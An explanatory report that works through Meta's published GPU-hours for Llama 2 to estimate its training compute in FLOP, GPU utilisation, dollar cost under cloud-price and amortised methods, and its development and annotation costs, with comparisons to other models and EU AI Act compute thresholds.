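# Training compute, dollar cost and carbon emissions of Meta's Llama 2

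## What Meta reported and what the GPU-hours cover

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Meta released it in July 2023. The four model sizes, 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B, are named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, each model learned to predict text from a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. Meta then trained the models further on example dialogues and human preferences to make the chat versions, called Llama 2-Chat.

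*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, reports that pretraining all four models took 3,311,616 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the allocation of one graphics processor (GPU) for one hour, whether or not it is fully busy. The GPUs were Nvidia A100s with 80 GB of memory. The paper estimates emissions at 539 tonnes of CO2 equivalent but gives no dollar cost or count of arithmetic operations. Outsiders have to work both out from the GPU-hours, so misreading the hours makes both estimates wrong.

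### The hours, the power figures and the two clusters

| Model | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | Share of all hours | Elapsed hours if 2,048 GPUs ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 184,320 | 400 W | 5.6% | 90 |
| 13B | 368,640 | 400 W | 11.1% | 180 |
| 34B | 1,038,336 | 350 W | 31.4% | 507 |
| 70B | 1,720,320 | 400 W | 51.9% | 840 |
| All four | 3,311,616 | | 100% | 1,617 |

The GPU-hours and the power figures are Meta's. The last two columns are arithmetic on Meta's hours and appear nowhere in the paper.

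The 70B model took 1,720,320 of the 3.3 million GPU-hours, a little over half. People can easily mistake the total for the 70B's own figure, because the 70B is the largest model and the one most often compared with rivals. That mistake overstates the 70B's cost, energy and emissions by a factor of 1.9.

Touvron and colleagues describe the power column as peak power capacity per GPU, "adjusted for power usage efficiency". That phrase refers to a ratio more often called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 10% to what the computers draw. But no such adjustment is visible in the column. The values of 400 W and 350 W are the power caps on the GPUs, and in the same section Touvron and colleagues write that their calculation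 leaves out cooling, networking and the non-GPU parts of the servers. The column therefore gives the maximum power draw of each GPU, not its measured power or the power used by the whole data centre.

The two values come from the two kinds of cluster Meta used to pretrain the models, its Research Super Cluster and its internal production clusters, both with A100s. The Research Super Cluster connects its machines with InfiniBand, a specialised and expensive network technology, and caps each GPU at 400 W. The production clusters cap each GPU at 350 W and use RoCE (RDMA over converged Ethernet), which lets machines read and write each other's memory directly over commodity Ethernet switches. Both networks link their endpoints at 200 gigabits per second. Touvron and colleagues compared the two and concluded that the cheaper RoCE scales almost as well as InfiniBand up to about 2,000 GPUs.

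Meta does not list which cluster each model ran on. In the power column, only the 34B has the 350 W figure, so it presumably ran on a production cluster and the other three on the Research Super Cluster.

### Why every figure divides by 2,048

All four GPU-hour figures are exact multiples of 2,048. The 70B model's 1,720,320 hours would equal 2,048 GPUs running for 840 hours, or exactly 35 days. On the same number of GPUs, the other three models would take 90, 180 and 507 hours. Four unrelated whole numbers would all be divisible by 2,048 only about once in 18 trillion tries, so the figures were probably calculated by multiplying a number of GPUs by an elapsed time. Touvron and colleagues don't say this, and the arithmetic doesn't show how many GPUs they used, since 1,024 GPUs running for 70 days would give the same total as 2,048 running for 35.

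The paper on the first Llama models strengthens the case for 2,048 GPUs. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that they trained their 65B model on 2,048 A100s and that a pass over 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days. Their table gives that model 1,022,362 GPU-hours, which is 2,048 GPUs × 20.8 days × 24 hours, to the nearest hour. For OPT-175B, an older Meta model included for comparison, they stated their assumption of 34 days on 992 A100s, and 992 × 34 × 24 is exactly the 809,472 GPU-hours in their table. Several of the same researchers also worked on the Llama 2 paper, and it would be a little surprising if they had changed how they calculated GPU-hours.

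A figure built this way measures how long Meta reserved the GPUs, but not how hard they worked. It also depends on what Meta counted as elapsed time. Large training runs crash, and engineers restart them from a saved copy of the model, losing some work each time. The Llama 1 paper gives a processing speed of around 380 tokens per second per GPU, and at that speed 1.4 trillion tokens take 20.8 days without interruption. So the hours reported for the 65B model may leave out time lost to crashes. The Llama 2 hours may leave it out too, or they may be measured elapsed time that includes stoppages.

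Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the GPU-hours include failed or restarted runs. They define the hours only as the total GPU time "required for training each model", which could mean either. The figures are round (exactly 35 days for the 70B, and exactly twice as long for the 13B as for the 7B), so they look more like planned or rounded durations than logged ones, but that is a guess. Meta did not publish the material that would settle the question. OSAI Index's *Llama 2*, an entry in an outside audit of how open AI models are, reports that reviewers found no training, fine-tuning or evaluation code, only a minimal example for loading and running the models.

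### The 34B model that disappears from the model card

The 34B model took 31% of the GPU-hours. Meta did not release it with the others because, according to Touvron and colleagues, they lacked time to "sufficiently red team" it, meaning to deliberately try to make it produce harmful outputs. The paper's table still includes the model.

The public model card, the short specification sheet that comes with the downloads, omits the 34B model. In the copy that Microsoft hosts, Meta's *Llama-2-7b*, the table has rows only for the 7B, 13B and 70B. Their GPU-hours add up to 2,273,280, but the printed total is still 3,311,616. The difference is exactly the 34B's 1,038,336 hours, and the emissions total also still includes the 34B.

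Pretraining the three models listed on the model card, which are the ones people could download in 2023, took 2.27 million GPU-hours. The card's total of 3.3 million covers pretraining for the whole family, so someone who reads only the card will naturally overestimate the figure for those three models by 46%.

### Work outside the total

The GPU-hours cover only the pretraining of four models. They exclude the later stages that produced Llama 2-Chat, evaluation, and experiments before the final runs. According to the model card, fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation used third-party cloud computing as well as Meta's own machines. Meta gives no hours for any of the excluded work, but the Llama 2 paper has enough detail to put bounds on some of it.

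Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, was tiny compared with pretraining. Meta collected 27,540 examples and trained on them twice. Even if every example had filled the model's context of 4,096 tokens, the total would have been 226 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the 2 trillion used in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Annotators chose the better of two answers, a separate "reward model" learned to predict their choices, and Meta then trained the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The preference data, including public datasets, contained 2.9 million comparisons, with an average of about 600 tokens for a prompt and one response. One pass over both responses in every comparison is therefore about 3.5 billion tokens, or 0.17% of the pretraining corpus. The true figure is some multiple of this,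 because Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and retrained them as new data arrived, but it would take a great many rounds to be significant compared with pretraining.

For proximal policy optimisation, one of the reinforcement-learning methods, Touvron and colleagues report 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each on the 70B, or 18 to 37 hours of elapsed time. They don't give a GPU count. If Meta had used all 2,048 GPUs, the upper end would be 75,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the 70B's pretraining. It is unlikely that Meta used that many, since each iteration handled a batch of only 512.

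The compute used for rejection sampling, the other method, is harder to bound. The 70B chat model generated many answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scored highest. Meta produced five successive versions of the chat models, and the compute depends on how many prompts and answers per prompt it used for each. Meta's description of the method doesn't give those numbers. Touvron and colleagues describe the chat models as the result of several months of research "requiring significant computational and annotation resources".

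Experiments are probably the largest omission. Before a developer commits to a final run, it trains many smaller or partial models to choose settings, and the Llama 2 paper mentions such tests of its architectural changes. For the first Llama generation there is an estimate of what all this came to. In that paper Touvron and colleagues put the development of the models at 2,048 A100s for approximately five months, using 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The four final runs in their table add up to 777. Development as a whole thus took about 3.4 times the energy of the runs that produced the published models. In GPU-hours, on the same power assumptions, it is roughly 6.0 million against 1.8 million. (Six million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs is 122 days, closer to four months than five, so either the duration is loose or the GPUs were not always in use.)

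The same ratio would put Llama 2 at around 11 million GPU-hours. This inference is weak because Llama 2 kept most of its predecessor's architecture and training settings, which should have reduced the need for exploration, while months of work on the chat models would have added to the computing. The Llama 2 paper's section on hardware and carbon gives no development estimate like the earlier one, so the 3.3 million hours are best treated as a lower bound on the project's computing. Meta has not disclosed the total.

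### What Meta has disclosed since

Meta disclosed Llama 4's training compute in the same form, but with rounder numbers. The model card, which Microsoft also carries as Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours of pretraining on the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces the breakdown of 5.0 million hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, at 700 W per GPU. The reviewers gave Meta no credit for disclosing training compute because it had reported hours instead of arithmetic operations. They also marked the number of GPUs, the elapsed duration and the energy use as missing. Llama 2's table has the same gaps, but it gives GPU-hours to the single hour, which made the 2,048 pattern visible.

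The Llama 2 total includes the hours of an unreleased model, but the Llama 4 total does not. Scout and Maverick account for all 7.38 million of Llama 4's hours, so none are for Behemoth, a larger "teacher" model that Meta described as still in training when it announced the other two. Comparing the two totals directly is therefore misleading, even before allowing for the different chips.

Meta's announcements give less information about the Muse models of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April post on the first of them, gives only a relative figure. Meta fitted a trend to a series of small models and found that its new training method needed over an order of magnitude fewer operations than Llama 4 Maverick to reach a given level of performance. This comparison measures efficiency, so the actual run could still have been larger than Maverick's. In June, Meta's *Infrastructure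 Explained* (2026) referred to training "across thousands of GPUs" without giving an exact number.

Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released for download in August, is the closest of these in type to Llama 2. Its model card, as reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists the layers, attention heads and vocabulary size, but not GPU-hours, training-token count or emissions. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) named the gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre as the training site, but its account of how Meta scaled up the model doesn't include GPU-hours.

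## From GPU-hours to the number of operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run requires, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). Outsiders can estimate Llama 2's training compute in two ways. They can calculate it from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which Meta published. They can also multiply the GPU-hours by the speed of the GPUs, but this requires knowing how busy the GPUs were, which Meta did not state.

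### Counting from parameters and tokens

The usual rule for counting is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) puts this at 2 operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software, explains that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, which is used to continue the backward pass through the previous layer, and the other calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters. Together,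 they add 4 operations per parameter for each token.

For the 70B model, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Utilisation, inferred from the hours

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second (3.12 × 10¹⁴) in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training models like these. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this value. Utilisation is the number of operations the training required, divided by the number the processors could have done at peak speed in the same time. It is always well below 100%, because GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Without a utilisation figure from Meta, the formula can't give an independent estimate of the number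 of operations. However, dividing the counted operations by the number the GPUs could have done at peak speed in the reported hours gives the utilisation that Meta must have achieved.

| Model | FLOP by the counting rule | FLOP possible at peak in Meta's hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.07 × 10²³ | 41% |
| 13B | 1.56 × 10²³ | 4.14 × 10²³ | 38% |
| 34B | 4.08 × 10²³ | 1.17 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
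| 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.93 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| All four | 1.49 × 10²⁴ | 3.72 × 10²⁴ | 40% |

None of these figures is Meta's. They follow from Meta's hours, token count and nominal model sizes.

*Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation of large distributed training runs. All four models fall inside that range. This is a useful check on Meta's numbers, because a factor-of-two error in either the hours or the tokens would have put all four outside it.

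The GPUs may have done more arithmetic than the table above lists. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The table leaves out this repeated work, as do the utilisation figures in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same factor of 6 to a current model.

### Why the 34B comes out lowest

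The 34B model has 49% of the 70B's parameters but took 60% as many GPU-hours to train. At the 70B's utilisation, it would have needed about 840,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,038,336. The difference is about four days on 2,048 GPUs.

One candidate is the power cap. A GPU that reaches its limit at 350 W instead of 400 W has to lower its clock speed. But the cap is only 12.5% lower, and the 34B's utilisation is almost a fifth below the 70B's. Chips usually lose proportionally less speed than power, so the cap probably doesn't account for the whole gap. (It could account for the gap with the 13B, which is only about 7%.)

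The network could also explain the 34B's lower speed, if the model was trained on a production cluster with RoCE. But Touvron and colleagues concluded that RoCE scales almost as well as InfiniBand, which would be odd if it had reduced their speed by a fifth. By scaling, they presumably meant how well speed holds up as GPUs are added. A cluster can scale well even if its individual GPUs are slower, so their conclusion fits better with the power cap than with a slow network.

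The hours may also include time lost to interruptions. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 A100s, with hardware problems almost every week and a restart of the whole job whenever a single GPU failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that slow warm-up after each restart lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. If Meta counted interruptions for the 34B but used planned durations for the other three models, the 34B would look slower than it was. Its 507 elapsed hours (assuming 2,048 GPUs) are the least round of the four figures, which is consistent with logged time. These explanations are all guesses, and the first two also depend on the 350 W figure being correct.

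### Exact sizes and the operations the rule ignores

According to the configuration files that Meta distributed, the 70B has 68.98 billion parameters and the 7B has 6.74 billion. Meta didn't release the 34B, but Code Llama 34B, a programming model built on it, implies a size of 33.74 billion. Using exact counts lowers the 70B's estimated compute by 1.5% and the 7B's by 3.7%. It also removes about half of the apparent difference in utilisation between the 7B and the 13B.

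A larger correction comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in its context. Comparing tokens with one another takes operations that involve no parameters, so the factor of 6 misses them. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* adds them as a second term:

FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × context length

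Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The 70B model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 4,096 tokens, so the second term is 32 billion operations per token. The first term is 414 billion, so attention adds 7.8%.

That is an upper estimate, because it counts comparisons between every pair of tokens in the context. A language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, and a "causal mask" blocks the later ones. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) therefore halves the attention count. Both conventions are in use, and the choice changes the total by about 4%.

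| Model (layers × width) | Nominal size | Exact size | Exact size, half attention | Exact size, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (32 × 4,096) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 13B (40 × 5,120) | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| 34B (48 × 8,192) | 4.08 | 4.05 | 4.24 | 4.44 |
| 70B (80 × 8,192) | 8.40 | 8.28 | 8.60 | 8.92 |
| All four | 14.9 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 16.1 |

The values are in units of 10²³ FLOP and are calculations from the formulas above.

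Attention accounts for a larger share of operations in small models because the attention term grows in proportion to width, while the number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of width. Full attention adds 16% to the operations for the 7B, twice the percentage it adds for the 70B. In *ForgeTrain*, it makes up 18.8% of all operations for a model with 0.5 billion parameters at the same context length.

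The remaining corrections are small. The rule counts 6 operations for each parameter in the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, although looking up a row takes no arithmetic. That overstates the 7B's compute by 1.9% and the 70B's by 0.4%. Meta's token count, printed as 2.0 trillion, could be off by 2.5% from rounding alone. With all of this included, the 70B's compute is between about 8 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 34B still has the lowest utilisation under every convention.

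### Published estimates

*Compute-intensive models*, an online table of Epoch AI's data, lists the 70B at 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. In the notes to the entry, counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³, and the hardware method, with an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives 7.7 × 10²³. Epoch doesn't explain there how it chose 8.1 × 10²³, but that is the average of the two.

In its current database documentation, Epoch AI also gives the 70B a utilisation of 0.4191975017. This is exactly Epoch's compute figure, 8.1 × 10²³, divided by the peak capacity of Meta's GPU-hours. Because the compute figure itself seems to rest partly on the assumed 40% utilisation, the result is circular as evidence of how well Meta's GPUs performed. The same entry lists 1,000 GPUs and 1,728 hours of training. Touvron and colleagues report neither number, and their product is 0.4% more than the reported GPU-hours, so both are probably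 rounded guesses.

Epoch AI labels the entry "Confident", meaning a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three. For the 70B, that would be 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The label is a broad category, and this range is far too wide because its top exceeds what the GPUs could have done at full speed in the reported hours. When Epoch has enough information for both methods, it prefers counting operations to the hardware method, because counting doesn't require a guess about utilisation. That preference seems right for Llama 2, since assuming 30% to 50% utilisation would give 5.8 to 9.7 × 10²³ operations, a much wider spread than the one from exact sizes and attention.

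AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in an introductory talk in November 2023 that training the 70B model took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a rounder figure that is consistent with the other estimates.

### Two comparable runs

K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 A100s, is close in size to Llama 2 70B and has the same number of layers and the same width. Liu and colleagues report that it matched Llama 2 70B on various benchmarks with about 35% fewer FLOP. K2's main training stage used 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the counting rule, which is exactly 35% below the 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. A later stage for longer contexts used another 69.3 billion tokens, which reduces the saving to 32%. Liu and colleagues therefore appear to have used the same rule and the same value for Llama 2, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but can't show whether the rule is right.

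Checking utilisation requires a training run with published GPU-hours. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70B model that a Swiss supercomputing centre trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model's developers estimate that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% more than the simple rule gives, and about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's Grace-Hopper modules. If each module has the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, utilisation was about 32%.

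Those 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. With these overheads included, the developers expect such a run to take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would lower the apparent utilisation to 21%. If Llama 2's hours included the same proportion of lost time, the 70B's GPUs would have run at about 64% utilisation between interruptions, well above the typical range. Meta's hours for the 70B therefore probably include little downtime, either because there was little or because Meta didn't count it.

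### An experiment outside the total

The counting rule also gives the compute for some of the experiments that Meta's GPU-hours exclude. In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues compare three attention designs by training a 30B model with each on 150 billion tokens. Each run comes to 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the three together come to 8.1 × 10²², almost as much as pretraining the 7B model.

Meta also compared context lengths of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, again training each model on 150 billion tokens. The 2,048-token model has the same scores on the HellaSwag and HumanEval benchmarks as the baseline in the attention test, so it is probably the same model. If so, the context test added only one run, and the two experiments together took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is 240,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the reported total.

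These are only the tests that Meta published. Repeated runs can add up to far more, as they did for *Pythia* (2023), a suite of eight research models. Training all eight once took 136,070 A100-hours, but the researchers trained two versions of each model and then had to retrain both sets, which brought the total to 544,280 A100-hours.

### Llama 2 on today's scale

Llama 2's training compute is small by current standards. Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 45 times that of Llama 2 70B and 26 times that of the whole Llama 2 family. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 550 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

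The EU's AI Act bases some legal duties on training-compute thresholds of this scale. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that can generate text normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations.

The 13B, 34B and 70B models fall between the two thresholds, and no plausible correction to the estimates would change that. The 70B used about a twelfth of the compute at which the presumption of systemic risk begins. The 7B is below both thresholds, but close to the lower one. Its estimate rises from 8.4 × 10²² to 9.4 × 10²² FLOP if the calculation uses the model's exact size and counts attention in full. By that estimate, training on 7% more tokens would have taken it past 10²³.

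## From GPU-hours to dollars

Meta published no dollar cost for Llama 2, but outsiders have estimated it in two ways. The cloud-price method multiplies the GPU-hours by a rental price per GPU-hour. The amortised method adds the value that owned hardware loses during the training run to the cost of the electricity used. For the 70B model, the best-known cloud-price estimate is $3.9 million, while the amortised method gives about $1.1 million.

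### What the hours would cost to rent

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, includes an estimate made with Epoch AI that training the 70B model cost $3,931,897. Dividing that by Meta's 1,720,320 GPU-hours gives $2.29 per GPU-hour.

The estimate is less precise than its seven digits imply, because it depends on which rental price the researchers picked. They collected old price lists from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and used the rate for a three-year commitment from about two months before training would have started. Where a price was missing, they substituted one from another date or provider, or worked out the three-year rate from the provider's usual discount. They also adjusted the costs for inflation, so $2.29 may not match any price a cloud company charged.

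A year later, AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed the same model at $3 million. The researchers write that they updated their estimates, but give no reason for the lower figure. The estimate may not have changed, because the 2025 chart shows only whole millions, and cutting the decimals off $3.9 million leaves $3 million. Six other models appear in both editions with costs in the millions, but they can't show whether the decimals were cut or rounded, because all six had 2024 figures with a decimal part below one half, which would look much the same either way. If the estimate did fall to around $3 million, the implied rate is between $1.45 and $2.03 per GPU-hour. AI Index (2026) has no training-cost section in the corresponding chapter, so there is no newer figure to check against.

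Andrej Karpathy's slides for his talk *Intro to LLMs* (2023) give a lower cost of about $2 million, for 6,000 GPUs running for 12 days. That is 1,728,000 GPU-hours, within half a percent of Meta's figure, at about $1.16 each. Epoch's database entry lists 1,000 GPUs and 1,728 hours, which gives exactly the same total, so one may have come from the other. The 6,000 GPUs are hard to reconcile with Meta's account, in which the network comparison goes up to only about 2,000, but this doesn't affect the cost, which depends only on the total hours. Karpathy doesn't explain the price in the slides.

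Rental prices tend to overstate what training costs a company like Meta, which ran Llama 2 on its own clusters. A cloud provider's prices have to include a profit and cover the hours when nobody rents its machines. Large customers also pay less than the list price. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked cloud providers for custom quotes, and some were substantially below the public prices. This is why they, and the AI Index before them, used the three-year rate even for training runs that last weeks.

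### What the hardware lost in value

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised method for large models. It starts from the purchase price of a GPU with its share of the server and network, reduces that to what the equipment was worth when training began, and charges the training run for the value lost while it lasted:

start value per GPU = purchase cost per GPU × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

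hardware cost ≈ start value per GPU × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.14 is a rate of depreciation in orders of magnitude per year, so hardware keeps about 72% of its value each year. Cottier and colleagues took this rate from how fast GPU performance per dollar improves, reasoning that old chips lose value because better ones appear. They ignored breakdowns because Nvidia's warranty covers defective parts.

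No published calculation applies the formula to the 70B in full, but the inputs are available:

1. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Nvidia's complete eight-GPU servers cost 1.66 times as much as the GPUs alone, and networking between servers multiplies the total by another 1.23. That makes about $30,600 per GPU.
2. After two years of depreciation, this falls to about $16,100.
3. Meta's 1,720,320 GPU-hours are 196 GPU-years. Multiplying by the start value and by 0.322 (0.14 × ln 10) gives $1.02 million.

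If Meta used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the equipment was worth about $33 million when training began and lost about 3% of that value over the next 35 days.

Electricity adds only about $90,000 to the 70B's estimated cost, bringing the total to $1.1 million, or $0.64 per GPU-hour. This calculation assumes 0.8 kW of server capacity per GPU and a price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. It also follows Cottier and colleagues in assuming that GPU servers draw 75% of their maximum power on average and that a large technology company's data centre has a PUE of 1.1.

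The two years are approximate. Cottier and colleagues list a $15,000 price and a May 2020 release date for the A100 with 40 GB of memory. Their dating rules allow 90 days for delivery and 60 days between the end of training and publication. Under those rules, the hardware would have been 2.7 years old and its cost would be $0.8 million. Llama 2 used the 80 GB version, and its later release and presumably higher price would both raise that estimate.

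Epoch AI's table of amortised training costs does not include Llama 2. The nearest match is InternLM, a Chinese model from the same month, which is listed at $2 million for 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling that cost to Epoch's figure of 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the 70B suggests $1.2–2.0 million, allowing for rounding. Epoch's table is in 2023 dollars, whereas the calculation above uses a 2020 hardware price. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between those years, so the calculated cost of the 70B would be about $1.3 million in 2023 dollars.

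### How far to trust the amortised figure

For GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range of their method at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For the 70B model, that is $0.3 million to $4.4 million, which includes every cloud-price figure above. Much of this uncertainty comes from the GPU-hours, which they had to guess to within a factor of three for most models but which Meta published for Llama 2. The largest remaining unknown is the price Meta paid for its GPUs, which Cottier and colleagues treat as uncertain by a factor of two.

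The depreciation rate has little effect on the hardware cost. At a faster rate, the training run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but the hardware is also worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel. Across the range that Cottier and colleagues tested, from 0.10 to 0.18, the 70B's hardware cost varies only between $0.87 million and $1.09 million.

The estimates could be checked against real spending for only two models, one of which was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that took 1.16 million A100-hours to train. The cloud-price estimate for BLOOM was $2.0 million and the amortised estimate was $0.8–0.9 million. The project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If the run also used 37% of the grant, it cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate.

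The other was Meta's OPT-175B, whose engineers recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour in their logbook. Over 793.5 hours, that comes to $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low. On 992 A100s, $2,500 an hour is $2.52 per GPU-hour, more than the AI Index's rate for Llama 2. However, Meta trained OPT on rented cloud machines, so the logbook is weak evidence about the cost of running Llama 2 on clusters that Meta owned.

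The amortised method also leaves out some of an owner's costs, including the data-centre building, maintenance, operations staff and interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware. The 70B therefore probably cost Meta more than $1.1 million. These extras are unlikely to have more than tripled the total, so it was probably below $3.9 million.

| Basis for the hourly rate | Per GPU-hour | 70B | All four models |
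|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | $0.64 | $1.1M | $2.1M |
| Karpathy's slides | $1.16 | $2.0M | $3.8M |
| AI Index 2025, taking $3M as exact | $1.74 | $3.0M | $5.8M |
| AI Index 2024 | $2.29 | $3.9M | $7.6M |
| Meta's logbook for OPT-175B | $2.52 | $4.3M | $8.3M |

The AI Index and Karpathy published totals for the 70B only. The amortised row and the whole last column are calculations from Meta's hours.

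None of these amounts would have been enough to buy the hardware. At $30,600 per GPU, 2,048 A100s with their servers and networking would have cost about $63 million, roughly 60 times the hardware cost charged to the 70B. Cottier and colleagues find that buying the hardware for a large model generally costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortised cost of training it. For GPT-4, they estimate $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million for the training run. The purchase price is more useful for judging who can afford to train such a model, while the amortised cost better reflects what one more model costs a company that already has the machines.

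### Experiments, staff and annotators

Besides pretraining, developers pay for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation. To account for these, Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. The evidence for this factor is thin. OPT's developers put their total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run, an estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure put experimentation at half the amount of training, and about 63% of BLOOM's compute was used for smaller models.

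Llama 2 cannot fall in the lower part of that range if the 70B counts as the final run, because the four pretraining runs alone used 1.9 times the 70B's compute. The median of 2.2 would leave only 470,000 GPU-hours for everything else, and the experiments described in the Llama 2 paper's appendix would use about half of that. The first Llama generation was above the range, with development taking 5.9 times the GPU-hours of its largest model.

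| Development compute | GPU-hours | At $0.64 | At $2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times the 70B | 3.8 million | $2.4M | $9.5M |
| 4 times the 70B | 6.9 million | $4.4M | $17M |
| Same ratio to pretraining as the first Llama | about 11 million | $7M | $28M |

Staff costs are harder to estimate because Meta hasn't disclosed how long people worked on the project. For most models, Cottier and colleagues count the contributors named in the paper and assume that each spent about 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a 90% range of 5% to 80%. They use a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including equity and benefits. The Llama 2 paper lists 68 authors, so this method gives 13.6 full-time positions and a cost of $4.5 million a year. Six months of work would cost $2.2 million, close to the $2.4 million in the top row of the table, so staff would account for a little under half of the combined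 total. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost. But 20% seems low for a team producing a flagship model, and at 80% the cost would be $18 million a year.

Human annotation may have cost more than pretraining. Meta paid outside vendors for about 1.4 million of the 2.9 million comparisons used to train the reward models. When Llama 2 came out, Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated the market price of this data. In his first post on the model, he gave $25 million in the summary and $20 million further down, then crossed out the $20 million and replaced it with "$8million+".

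Lambert explained in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* that he had confused prompts with turns and missed a dividing factor, since a conversation contains about four turns. His corrections are not quite consistent. He described the error as a factor of two in one post, but his estimate fell from $20 million to $8 million, a factor of 2.5, and dividing by all four turns would have given $5 million. The $25 million figure also stayed in the summary, where a reader could still take it for his current view. The corrected $8 million is about $5.60 per comparison. That total is still nearly four times the amortised cost of pretraining all four models, and about the same as the highest cloud-price figure for them.

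Lambert still expected the whole project to have cost $20–45 million. Annotation at $8 million, compute at the 2.2-times estimate, and six months to a year of staff time at the 20% assumption add up to $13–22 million, which only just reaches his range. A total near the middle of his range would require either far more experimentation, as with the first Llama, or a team working closer to full time.

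### The same hours at 2026 prices

Renting an A100 from a large cloud company can still cost more than the AI Index assumed for 2023. The prices below are on-demand rates for the 80 GB version in June 2026, from two gpu-cost.pages.dev pages, *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (2026) and *NVIDIA A100 80GB rental price per hour* (2026). Each total is the hourly rate multiplied by Meta's GPU-hours.

| Provider | Per GPU-hour | 70B | All four models |
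|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | $0.74 | $1.3M | $2.5M |
| Hyperstack | $1.35 | $2.3M | $4.5M |
| Amazon | $3.43 | $5.9M | $11.4M |
| Microsoft | $3.67 | $6.3M | $12.2M |
| Google | $5.07 | $8.7M | $16.8M |

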